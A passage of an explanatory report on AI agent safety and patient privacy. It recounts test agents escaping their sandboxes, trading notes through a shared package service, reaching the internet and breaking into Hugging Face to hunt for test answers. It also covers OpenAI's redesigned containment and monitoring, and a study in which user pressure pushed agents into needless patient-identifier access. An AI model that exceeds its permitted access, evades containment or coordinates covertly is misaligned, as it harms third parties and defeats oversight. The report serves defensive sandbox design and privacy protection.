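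According to the first disclosure of the test (OpenAI, 2026), it ran in a "highly isolated environment" where the agents could use the network only to install packages through Artifactory, a commercial package service that OpenAI hosted on its own machines. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet, which the containers could not reach directly. But many containers shared the same Artifactory service and a credential that let them write files to it as well as download packages.

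The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and used versions of the models that refused less often. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of what followed.

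### Missing files in May

The behaviour began two months earlier, in training runs on much more ordinary tasks. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying and attempted to reach the files through Artifactory. It failed, but left a file behind in the service.

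On 12 May an agent in another run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note asking for it in Artifactory, the package service. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board. The shared credential let the agents do this without exploiting any flaw. By 26 May they had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the board.

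OpenAI missed several chances to stop them. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the later security response didn't understand the significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other machines. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

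On 4 July the agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it went down. Investigators found that an intruder had gained administrator access to the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaw it knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

### From the package service to Hugging Face

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and start a new message board |
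| 9 | Two agents separately gain full control of the virtual machines that host their sandboxes |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them on the board |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
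| 21 | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

The agents were looking for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets. They also obtained production credentials and limited internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a connected cluster. They searched the company's Slack messages too, according to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

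The alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents first gained internet access on 8 July, and even then it concerned their attacks on OpenAI's own systems. That day, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take over a machine in OpenAI's research cluster. Green criticises the company for leaving the flaw unpatched for weeks.

No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Longer reasoning also made an agent more likely to join in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, and now attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The break-in didn't improve the scores. Most of the agents already had their flag, but they had read about the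 benchmark online and believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

When one of the agents that controlled its virtual machine tried to connect to the internet directly, the network rules blocked it, so it went through Artifactory instead. The sandbox had to permit connections to this package service, so the whole boundary was only as secure as that one program. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) that an environment connected to a package service was never truly sealed off. The article also quotes an OpenAI employee who said the company closely monitored agents on its Codex platform but by default didn't monitor models under evaluation.

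### The redesign

On 20 July, OpenAI required all workloads in this research environment to run in a microVM and at first blocked all of their outbound network access. It later removed Artifactory from the environment. The permanent design is based on the assumption that agents will break into some part of it, and is meant to prevent any single failure from letting them escape.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in a virtual machine. Two independent layers control the network, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, so an agent that takes over its sandbox and switches off the first layer should still be restricted by the second. OpenAI also added controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundary. These address an incident on 19 July, when agents with stolen credentials created new connections that could have opened part of OpenAI's internal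 systems to internet traffic.

OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share. The riskiest workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another system, and can use only a service that supplies cached copies of web content for specific tasks. This change is the most relevant to the July escape, but it makes work somewhat less convenient for researchers because an agent can no longer download arbitrary packages.

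The last part is faster detection and shutdown. OpenAI is building tools to halt all tests of a certain type, or all runs of a certain agent, at once. Automated monitors examine the models' reasoning and actions and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the models it watches. The company says its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it improved those monitors using knowledge of what the agents had done, so they may be less effective against new behaviour.

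### The September escape and the pause

On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS lookups. DNS traffic had also leaked from Amazon's code interpreter. According to Green, the agent used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. It ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), and TechSpot adds that the kill switch failed.

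OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI compares the ideal version of this documentation to the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power require, and concedes that it can't yet match their rigour.

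Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI then resumed training with stronger defences. It had already redesigned the sandbox to withstand such attacks before this test, so the results are a good reason to test sandboxes repeatedly.

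OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out controls for research, staff use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* ("OpenAI publishes three-stage safeguards for AI in development") that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. At the slow leak rate assumed earlier for the patient file, about 17 complete records could leave in 35 seconds, compared with about 4,500 in two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, so the speed of detection still matters more.

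### Incidents at other organisations

Tests at both OpenAI and UK AISI have affected outsiders. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident at the institute in which agents in a cybersecurity test went beyond the limits of their task and took sustained action against real people. The agents didn't have to break out, because UK AISI had given them internet access, which a real attacker would have.

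The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened control of internet access, added monitoring while the tests run, and began a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. The review matters because a stronger boundary wouldn't stop an agent that has permission to cross it.

Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. Booth reports that the company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers. Green says Anthropic has since discovered internal incidents similar to OpenAI's, and mentions a case in which Google's Gemini attacked some websites. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Meta has also disclosed incidents during evaluations.

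### What an ordinary research group should change

Most research groups work under much safer conditions than OpenAI did in July. They use released models with the usual safeguards, give them less time to reason, and rarely ask them to attack anything. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the Codex product's harness and instructions cut the rate to less than 1% of the original. OpenAI also found that Codex's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are OpenAI's figures about its own products, but the drop is large enough to suggest that a group using a standard agent to analyse materials data is unlikely to see anything like the July break-in.

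The events of May are more relevant to such a group. They started with a spreadsheet and a missing protein file, and research projects are full of dead links and missing files. The agents involved were still in training and lacked the safeguards of a released product, so ordinary agents may not react the same way as often. Still, the precautions take little effort. Before starting hundreds of runs, the group should check that each task has all the files and software it needs, and tell the agent that it may stop and report that a task is impossible. OpenAI counts the lack of that option among the main causes of the behaviour.

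Each run should have its own credential for the package mirror, which permits downloads but not uploads, and the mirror should supply only packages that someone has already copied to it. If the mirror fetches new packages from the internet on request, it is a connection to the internet, and the group should protect it as one. The simplest solution is to include all the packages in the image and give the container no network, as in the Slurm job above.

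Groups that test hacking skills, or that remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, are in a situation much closer to OpenAI's. But they usually have fewer security staff than OpenAI, and no outside provider watches what their models do. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its research model soon. These groups need virtual machines, two separate network barriers and a person who can stop a run at any hour. They should also keep such tests off any cluster that holds patient data or other people's work. Groups that can't meet these conditions should leave the tests to an organisation that can.

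The hospital's readmissions agent is one of the safer cases, but it could easily run into a missing file, such as a table of diagnosis codes that the data refers to but nobody copied into the sandbox. The agent might then search every folder it can open, or try to download the table. The analyst can avoid this by first running the task with synthetic records to find out which files and packages it needs, and then building them into the image.

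## What the model reads and who receives it

Whatever the readmissions agent prints goes to the model, even when the sandbox's network is closed. Who can read that text, and for how long, depends on the provider's terms and which of its features the hospital uses.

### One row of the patient file

Suppose the analyst gives the agent the original file, without the masking described earlier, and the agent's first script prints a few rows to see what they look like. This is one of them:

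```
code   age  admitted    discharged  diagnosis      comment                       readmitted
P2041  71   2025-03-03  2025-03-09  heart failure  Lives alone above the bakery  yes
```

The row has no name in it, but a neighbour could probably recognise the patient.

The harness sends the whole conversation with every call to the model, so a row printed after the first of 200 calls is sent 199 times unless the harness shortens the conversation.

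The harness may also keep a copy. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code stores session transcripts as plain text on the user's computer for 30 days by default, so that the user can resume a session. The row would then be on the analyst's laptop even if the patient file never was. If the analyst reports a fault with the built-in feedback command, Anthropic receives the full conversation and keeps it for five years. Some organisations also use Anthropic's Compliance API to access records of their staff's activity. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, session transcripts stored there are kept for six years by default, or 30 days if the organisation has turned on the settings for health data. The hospital's own monitoring system may hold another record, because Claude Code has an optional tracing feature that, according to Anthropic, links each prompt to the tool runs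 it triggers.

The provider may log the row too. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Google Cloud may store logged prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read those its systems flag. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

A lawsuit can extend these retention periods. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, asked the court to make the company keep all user content indefinitely. OpenAI opposed the demand but told API customers without a zero-retention agreement that it affected their data.

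With a hosted code interpreter, the provider has the whole file, not just the printed rows. At Anthropic, an uploaded file can stay in the container for the container's full 30-day lifetime, and any files that the code saves for download stay until someone deletes them. OpenAI discards the data in a *Code Interpreter* container after 20 minutes without use. But if the analyst first uploaded the patient file through OpenAI's separate file service, that copy stays until someone deletes it.

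### Zero retention and its exceptions

Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the answer. It still receives and processes them, so the agreement shortens the exposure but doesn't prevent it. These agreements also don't cover many features that a data science agent would use. The table draws on the terms of Anthropic and OpenAI and on Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

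| Provider | Model calls by default | Hosted code sandbox | Limits of zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 days for Claude Code and the newest models | Up to 30 days | Excludes code execution, stored files, batch jobs and Anthropic's hosted connector feature |
| OpenAI | Abuse logs for up to 30 days; some responses for at least 30 days | Until 20 minutes after last use | Excludes stored files, batch jobs, fine-tuning and saved conversations |
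| Google Cloud | Logged prompts for up to 90 days; cached data for up to 24 hours | Saved snapshots last as long as the sandbox | Customers must avoid the sandbox service and change several defaults |

An analyst can unknowingly use features that such an agreement doesn't cover. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its API to block excluded features, so a request that uses hosted code execution may go through, and Anthropic then keeps the data for the usual period. Newer versions of its web search and web fetch tools run code in the background, so they aren't covered either unless the developer turns that function off. Approvals also don't carry over between companies. A customer with zero retention at OpenAI has to apply again to use the same models through Google Cloud.

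The hospital can avoid the largest exclusion by running the code in its own sandbox, so that the provider receives the prompts but never holds the file. With Anthropic's bash tool, the model requests commands and the customer's machines run them. This tool is eligible for zero retention, but the hosted code execution tool is not.

The newest models are harder to get on these terms. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors, and Google Cloud warns that zero retention may be impossible with some advanced features. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains why providers want to keep more. Some serious misuse is visible only across many interactions, such as when someone disguises a threat as a series of routine research questions. A provider that deletes each prompt immediately can't look for such patterns.

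OpenAI lets automated systems examine content that stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn what type of activity the system detected, but not what the prompts contained. Anthropic now has a comparable arrangement for eligible organisations, which makes its newest models available without Anthropic storing the content. This is a better compromise for a hospital than letting the provider keep a copy for 30 days, though the hospital has to secure one more store of patient data. The readmissions task could also use an older model with ordinary zero retention, because a regression on 50,000 rows doesn't need the most capable model.

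### Sending summaries instead of rows

Another approach is to limit what reaches the model. *CEDAR* (Saha Roy, Hinze and colleagues, 2026) describes a data science agent from the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS that leaves the data on the user's system. The user fills in a form with the task, a description of the data and the measures of success. One language model agent then chooses each step, a second writes the explanations and a third writes Python code, which runs in a Docker container with access to the data.

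All three agents receive the same summary of the work so far. It contains the explanations and the code that ran successfully, but only the first 20 lines of each output. If the latest code failed, the summary includes the last 20 lines of the error message. CEDAR then cuts the summary to its most recent 10,000 characters.

Saha Roy and colleagues say that only snapshots and aggregate statistics reach the model. But the cuts, like the 20-line limit in the readmissions setup, shorten the text without filtering its content. If the code prints the top of the patient file, the snapshot will contain those rows, and one summary could hold five complete records.

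Error messages can also leak data. When Python fails to convert text into a number, the last line of the error usually quotes the text. If the age column contained a ward comment, the model would receive the comment.

Saha Roy and colleagues demonstrate CEDAR on public competition tasks and don't measure how much private data it would reveal. They set these limits mainly to keep prompts short. For sensitive data, CEDAR can use a model on the customer's own machines, so even the snapshots stay there.

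A hospital could build a stricter version with a harness that discards everything the code prints. The model would receive only the results of a few approved functions, such as the column names, the type of data in each column, the number of missing values and the count in each category. These are enough for it to write a regression. Debugging would take longer, because these results wouldn't show problems such as one ward entering the month before the day. Giving the model invented rows in the same format would help with some of these problems.

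Summaries can still identify people. The maximum of the age column is one patient's exact age. In a count by age band, diagnosis and month, a group may contain only one person. If the agent asks for the categories in the comment column, it gets a list of the comments, because nearly every comment is its own category.

Two summaries that are harmless separately can also reveal a patient's data together. Suppose 41 patients on a ward have a mean age of 70. The agent drops one row with a faulty date, and the mean of the remaining 40 is 69.5. The sum of their ages has fallen from 2,870 to 2,780, so the dropped patient is 90. Agents often produce such pairs by accident when they clean the data and rerun a table.

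The harness can withhold counts below ten, replace maximum values with ranges and block summaries of free text. These rules prevent the simplest disclosures, but checking what hundreds of summaries reveal in combination is much harder. The hospital should therefore treat summaries as lower-risk patient data and still check the provider's terms before sending them.

### Identifiers that never appear in the answer

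The readmissions agent doesn't need names or record numbers. A more general hospital agent may have a tool that returns them, and the hospital then depends on the agent to call it only when necessary. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested whether agents do this.

The experiment used 100 synthetic patients generated with Synthea. Their names, addresses, record numbers and other identifiers were replaced with planted markers that a program could later search for. One of the agent's three tools returned ten identifiers for a patient, and the other two returned clinical information and laboratory results with the identifiers removed. Five of the nine tasks, such as judging the stage of a patient's kidney disease, needed no identifiers. In the other four, such as looking up a record number, the answer was itself an identifier.

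Lee and colleagues varied the agent's standing instructions across four levels:

- an instruction to gather everything available with every tool, as a worst case
- an ordinary assistant prompt with no privacy rule
- an instruction to access identifiers only when strictly necessary
- an institutional policy, modelled on US health privacy rules, that designated the identifier tool as restricted

They also varied the user's request. In one version the user simply asked for the task. In the other six the user added pressure, for example by claiming to be a senior auditor, declaring an emergency, telling the agent to ignore privacy limits or stating falsely that someone had approved every tool call. Each model went through 22,000 trials per set of wordings. Three models ran with five sets and two with one, for a total of 374,000 trials.

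In each trial, the agent first decided which tools to call and then wrote its answer from the results. Lee and colleagues call it "silent access" when the agent called the identifier tool but none of the markers appeared in the answer. These are the rates on the tasks that needed no identifiers, leaving out the worst-case instruction:

| Model | Called the identifier tool unnecessarily | Did so with no marker in the answer |
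|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are worse than they would be in ordinary use, because most of the requests put pressure on the agent. With a plain request, the first three models made unnecessary calls in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials. The false claim of approval raised this to between 43% and 76%.

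Under the stricter institutional policy, unnecessary calls by these three models fell to between 1.3% and 6.7%, and all the remaining silent access came from requests that overrode the policy or claimed approval. But between 48% and 93% of the remaining unnecessary calls left no marker in the answer. A reviewer who read only the answers would have missed them, even though the model, and therefore its provider, had already received the identifiers.

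The extra information didn't clearly improve the work. Another model scored the answers on a four-point scale, and those written after an unnecessary call were no more complete overall. This result is less certain than the call rates, because a second scoring model often gave different scores to the answers it also rated.

Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary calls at any level, but when its instructions allowed access only if strictly necessary, it skipped 15.4% of the calls that the tasks required. An agent like this could fail to verify the patient's insurance number, and a hospital that tests only for excessive access would not detect the problem.

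Lee and colleagues then tested a checker that allows or blocks each call before it runs. They gave it 5,188 calls that DeepSeek had proposed under the institutional policy. The checker could read the request, the policy and the agent's reasoning, but not the identifiers.

| Checker | Unnecessary calls allowed (of 1,356) | Necessary calls blocked (of 3,832) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, checking its own calls | 0.9% | 1.3% |
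| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| A fixed rule for each type of task | 0% | 0% |

Without a check, silent access occurred in 3.72% of these trials. DeepSeek's check of its own calls cut this to about 0.02%, and the other two checks eliminated it. These reductions are best-case figures, because Lee and colleagues gave the model checkers the same criterion they had used to label the tasks, and the fixed rule used the labels themselves. The fixed rule is still the most useful result for a hospital. If staff know what type of task they are starting, the software can leave out the identifier tool without relying on a model's judgment. A second model is worth using only when users type free-form requests, and using one may send patients' details to a second company.

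The experiment simplified hospital conditions. Its tools answered every request, and its records separated identifiers from clinical facts. Real notes mix the two, as in the readmissions file, where "Lives alone above the bakery" is in a clinical column. The search for markers could also miss identifiers that the agent had paraphrased, so the silent-access rates are upper limits. No clinician checked which tasks needed identifiers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran only once each, and the models' reasoning settings differed, so the ranking is tentative. Lee and colleagues didn't test prompt injection, although a planted instruction could contain the same false claim of approval that worked so well when users made it.

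They ran the trials in May and June 2026, and newer models may behave differently. The method will remain useful, because a hospital can plant markers in its own test records and search the tool logs for them. For live systems, Lee and colleagues recommend logging every call with its task and purpose. They also recommend giving staff a recorded way to override a blocked call, since people tend to work around blocks that allow no exceptions.

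### What HIPAA requires

The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. Its minimum-necessary standard, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, requires them to "make reasonable efforts to limit protected health information to the minimum necessary" for the purpose. Requests and disclosures for treatment by a health care provider are exempt. Building a readmissions model for research or quality improvement is not treatment, so the standard applies. The file is still covered without names, because HIPAA's standard list of identifiers includes exact admission and discharge dates.

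*Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), tells organisations to evaluate their practices and improve safeguards where needed to limit unnecessary access. HHS says that the basic standard is role-based access, and that a hospital may rely on documents from a research ethics board to show that a researcher is requesting only what the study needs. The law therefore doesn't require anyone to justify each tool call. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and present their test as a stricter rule that an institution could choose for its agents. This seems sensible, because an agent can make more requests in an hour than a person in that role would make in weeks.

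A model provider that processes patient data for the hospital also needs a contract called a business associate agreement. The contract can't let the provider use the data in ways the Privacy Rule forbids for the hospital itself.

The agreement covers only certain products and settings, so signing it is not enough. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* lists the covered combinations. The hospital can use Anthropic's newest models through an API account with the HIPAA settings turned on. Claude Code used through an ordinary API account is covered only with zero retention, which normally rules out the newest models. On an Enterprise plan, Claude Code can be covered with the newest models if an administrator applies a special configuration.

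HIPAA coverage excludes hosted code execution and Anthropic's file storage, and an account with the HIPAA settings rejects requests that use them. The bash tool is covered, which is another reason for the hospital to run its own sandbox. Anthropic's web fetch tool can qualify for zero retention but not for HIPAA coverage. OpenAI's HIPAA agreement also excludes live web search, but it can cover a version that uses only stored pages if the customer also has zero retention.

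### What GDPR requires

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the hospital is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the model provider is normally a processor, which acts on the hospital's behalf. Pseudonymised records are still personal data for the hospital, and health data has extra protection. Article 5 limits processing to what the purpose requires, and this limit covers the rows an agent prints while debugging as well as the file itself.

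Article 28 of the GDPR allows the hospital to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and requires a binding contract. Under the contract, the processor must act only on documented instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, and delete or return it when the service ends. It must also allow audits and get the hospital's authorisation before bringing in another processor. The hospital therefore has to know every company in the chain. If it buys an agent from one firm that calls a model from a second, hosted by a third, each of them may receive patient data. A provider that keeps flagged prompts for its own safety monitoring may be acting for its own purposes and not only as a processor. The hospital's lawyers should settle this before anyone sends the first prompt. Large-scale use of health data also normally requires an impact assessment under Article 35.

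The location of the servers also matters, because GDPR restricts transfers out of the European Economic Area. OpenAI offers both storage and processing in Europe, but only to customers with approved retention controls. For several other regions, including the United Kingdom, it offers local storage without local processing, so a British hospital that selects the UK region could have its data stored there but processed in another country.

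### Conditions attached to research datasets

Research datasets often come with their own terms, which can forbid things that privacy law allows. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) shares human genomic data under controlled access, and its agreements bar approved users from passing the data to anyone outside the approved project. Since January 2025, institutions have also had to attest that all systems holding the data, including outside systems such as cloud services, meet the federal security standard NIST SP 800-171. Pasting such records into a public chatbot would break the rule against passing on the data. A model on an approved cloud platform may be acceptable, but the institution has to establish that the platform meets the standard and that its use fits the approved request.

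PhysioNet distributes MIMIC, a widely used collection of de-identified intensive care records. Its agreement with users forbids them from sharing access to restricted data with anyone else. In 2023 guidance, PhysioNet told researchers that this rules out sending the data to third parties through services such as ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. It pointed them instead to certain cloud services, provided they opt out of any human review of their prompts.

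An agent makes these terms easy to break by accident. A researcher who would never email the MIMIC files to a company may start a coding agent in the folder that contains them, and the agent's first command may print the top of each file, sending those lines to the model's provider. The researcher should check the dataset's current terms before starting the agent, and choose a locally run model if the terms don't allow outside providers.

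## Running the model inside the protected environment

If a dataset's terms or the hospital's own rules forbid sending rows to a model provider, the hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines. It can also run a model on rented cloud machines with confidential computing, which uses hardware-protected memory that the cloud operator cannot read.

Either way, no outside model provider receives or keeps what the readmissions agent prints. If the hospital runs the model on its own machines, it can also close the one outside connection that a hosted model needs.

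### A local model at University Hospital Bonn

University Hospital Bonn runs a service of this kind that can process patient records that still contain names. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a single server with eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs. In the pilot, the server ran a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters.

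Staff reach the service through a proxy that accepts connections only from the hospital's network. The model and the chat interface are on an internal network with no route out, except to specific addresses the firewall permits for systems they need, such as the hospital's login server. Automated tests try to reach public websites from inside the containers, and the containers shut down if a forbidden route opens.

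Nowak and colleagues built this setup because running a model locally doesn't make it secure. A misconfigured container or malicious code in a downloaded component could still leak data. Saved chats and logs also hold patient data that the hospital has to protect.

The service needed approval from five parts of the hospital. The data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days, and the information security officer required a live audit. The works council agreed on condition that nobody used the system to monitor staff. The compliance department required every user to take a training course, and the board provided the money.

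In a one-week pilot with 22 radiologists, monitoring found no breach of the network boundary. This shows that the rules held in ordinary use, but not that they would withstand a determined attack. The model took about three seconds to start answering and then produced about 25 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that speed, if the readmissions agent made 200 calls and wrote 500 tokens in each, it would wait about 77 minutes for the model. Nowak and colleagues expect newer hardware or a smaller model to be considerably faster.

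### RRBench: preparing data on ordinary computers

Few research groups have eight A100 GPUs. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models small enough to run on ordinary computers. Their benchmark, RRBench, uses data from Next Steps, which has surveyed the same people in England from age 14 to 32.

RRBench has 20 data-preparation tasks, in which the agent creates a total of 102 variables, such as ethnicity, body mass index and household income. For example, the survey may have recorded ethnicity several times under different categories, and the agent has to combine the answers into one variable. The agent receives the data files, a description of the columns and detailed rules for each variable, then writes and runs code in R, a statistical programming language, in a closed local environment.

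Nixon and colleagues compared the results cell by cell with a dataset prepared by experienced researchers. A categorical variable counted as correct if at least 95% of its cells matched, while a numerical variable had to match almost exactly. Each model attempted each task three times.

| Model | Hardware | Variables correct, average per task | Attempts with every variable correct |
|---|---|---|---|
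| Gemma 4 31B | High-end | 87.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | High-end | 87.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Mainstream | 81.0% | 60.0% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | High-end | 79.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | High-end | 79.6% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Mainstream | 68.4% | 53.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Mainstream | 62.0% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Lightweight | No valid output | No valid output |

"High-end" here means a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, or a Mac with at least 32 GB. "Mainstream" means a card with 8 to 16 GB or a standard laptop, and "lightweight" models can run without a graphics card. These categories are estimates for compressed models, so a research group should test the version that fits its machine.

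The headline figure of 87.9% is the average share of variables that the best model got right in each task. That model got a whole task right in 75% of attempts. The smallest model failed completely because it couldn't reliably format its tool calls. GPT-OSS-20B did about as well as two models that need more expensive hardware.

Most models handled variables with standard definitions, such as sex and body mass index. They struggled with variables that depend on one survey's own codes and rules, and none ever completed the housing task. Models also tended to fail more often on tasks with longer descriptions.

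The most worrying errors produced no warning. Ministral 3 14B labelled a set of missing income values "1" instead of "-1". Its script ran normally and the column looked plausible, but the error reversed a result when Nixon and colleagues used the data in a regression. Being in paid work at 19 went with an income at 32 that was £38.64 lower in the correct data and £10.60 higher in Ministral's, though the second difference was small enough to be chance. Gemma 4 31B's data gave the correct answer in all six regressions they checked.

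Missing values also accounted for many of the other errors. When Nixon and colleagues left missing values out of the comparison, Gemma 4 31B's share of correct variables rose from 86.2% to 94.4%. Accuracy also depended on how detailed the instructions were. With short prompts, closer to what a busy analyst might type, the best model got only 63.1% of its variables right.

If the hospital used one of these models to prepare the readmissions file, the analyst should write out the rules for missing values, read the code, and compare the counts in each category before and after. Even a variable that passed RRBench's 95% test could be wrong for 2,500 of the 50,000 stays.

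### Medication reviews inside an NHS environment

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, used open-weight models with a much larger collection of records, covering 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. Their secure research environment had two virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. One had two NVIDIA H100 GPUs and ran the main model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

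A regional data access group approved the study after a data protection impact assessment and granted access for five months. The NHS organisations responsible for the records could opt their patients out. The records were pseudonymised and contained no free-text notes. The reviewing clinician's software also ran inside the environment, so no patient data had to leave for grading.

The model read each patient's coded medical history, listed any problems with the medication and proposed what to do. It didn't write code or call tools, so the study tested its medical judgment more than its ability to work as an agent. An experienced clinician reviewed its answers for 277 patients, who were chosen to include many complicated cases.

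The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who didn't. But its answer was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). Normand and colleagues found 178 separate failures and attributed 86% to poor judgment of the context and 14% to wrong facts. In one case, a patient was taking two ramipril tablets of different strengths to reach a dose of 3.75 mg. The model treated the second tablet as a duplicate and recommended stopping it. The true results may be somewhat worse, because the clinician saw the model's answer before judging each case.

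Privacy measures may have contributed to some of the failures. For example, without the notes, the model had no information about what a frail patient wanted from treatment. The hospital faces the same trade-off when it removes the ward comments from the readmissions data.

The choice of model made a large difference. On an automated scale from 0 to 1, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.46 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 0.33. MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter model trained further on medical material, scored only 0.24, so a medical label alone isn't a good reason for a hospital to choose a model. Neither Normand and colleagues nor Nixon and colleagues tested any closed models, so their studies can't show how much accuracy a hospital loses by keeping its data inside the protected environment.

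### How confidential computing works

A cloud operator normally controls the software beneath its customers' virtual machines and can read the machines' memory. Encrypting the patient file on disk and in transit doesn't prevent this, because a program has to decrypt the data before analysing it.

Confidential computing protects the data while the program is using it, and it lets the hospital check the software before handing over any data. The steps below are based on Omega, a system for running agents in the cloud that Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) present in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*.

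1. The hospital inspects the software that will handle the data, including the model, and computes a fingerprint of it.
2. The operator starts the software in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the operator never receives. The protected system also computes its own fingerprints of the software as it loads.
3. The hospital sends the virtual machine a random number.
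4. The virtual machine returns an attestation report, which the processor has signed with a secret key held in the hardware. The report covers the random number and a new public key that the virtual machine has just created, and the software fingerprints come with it.
5. The hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with its own. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent, because otherwise the operator could replay an old report.
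6. If everything matches, the hospital uses the new public key to set up an encrypted channel. It can then send the patient file, or the key to an encrypted copy that is already in the cloud. The software decrypts the file only inside the protected memory.

If the operator swapped in a version of the software that secretly logged prompts, the fingerprint would change and the hospital would withhold the key. But attestation proves only which software is running, so someone still has to check that the software is safe, as with a pinned container image.

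Language models usually need a GPU, and a confidential virtual machine doesn't protect the GPU's memory, so the hospital also needs a GPU with a confidential mode, such as NVIDIA's H100 or B200. The GPU and the main processor encrypt the data they exchange, and the GPU supplies its own attestation report.

### What the protection costs

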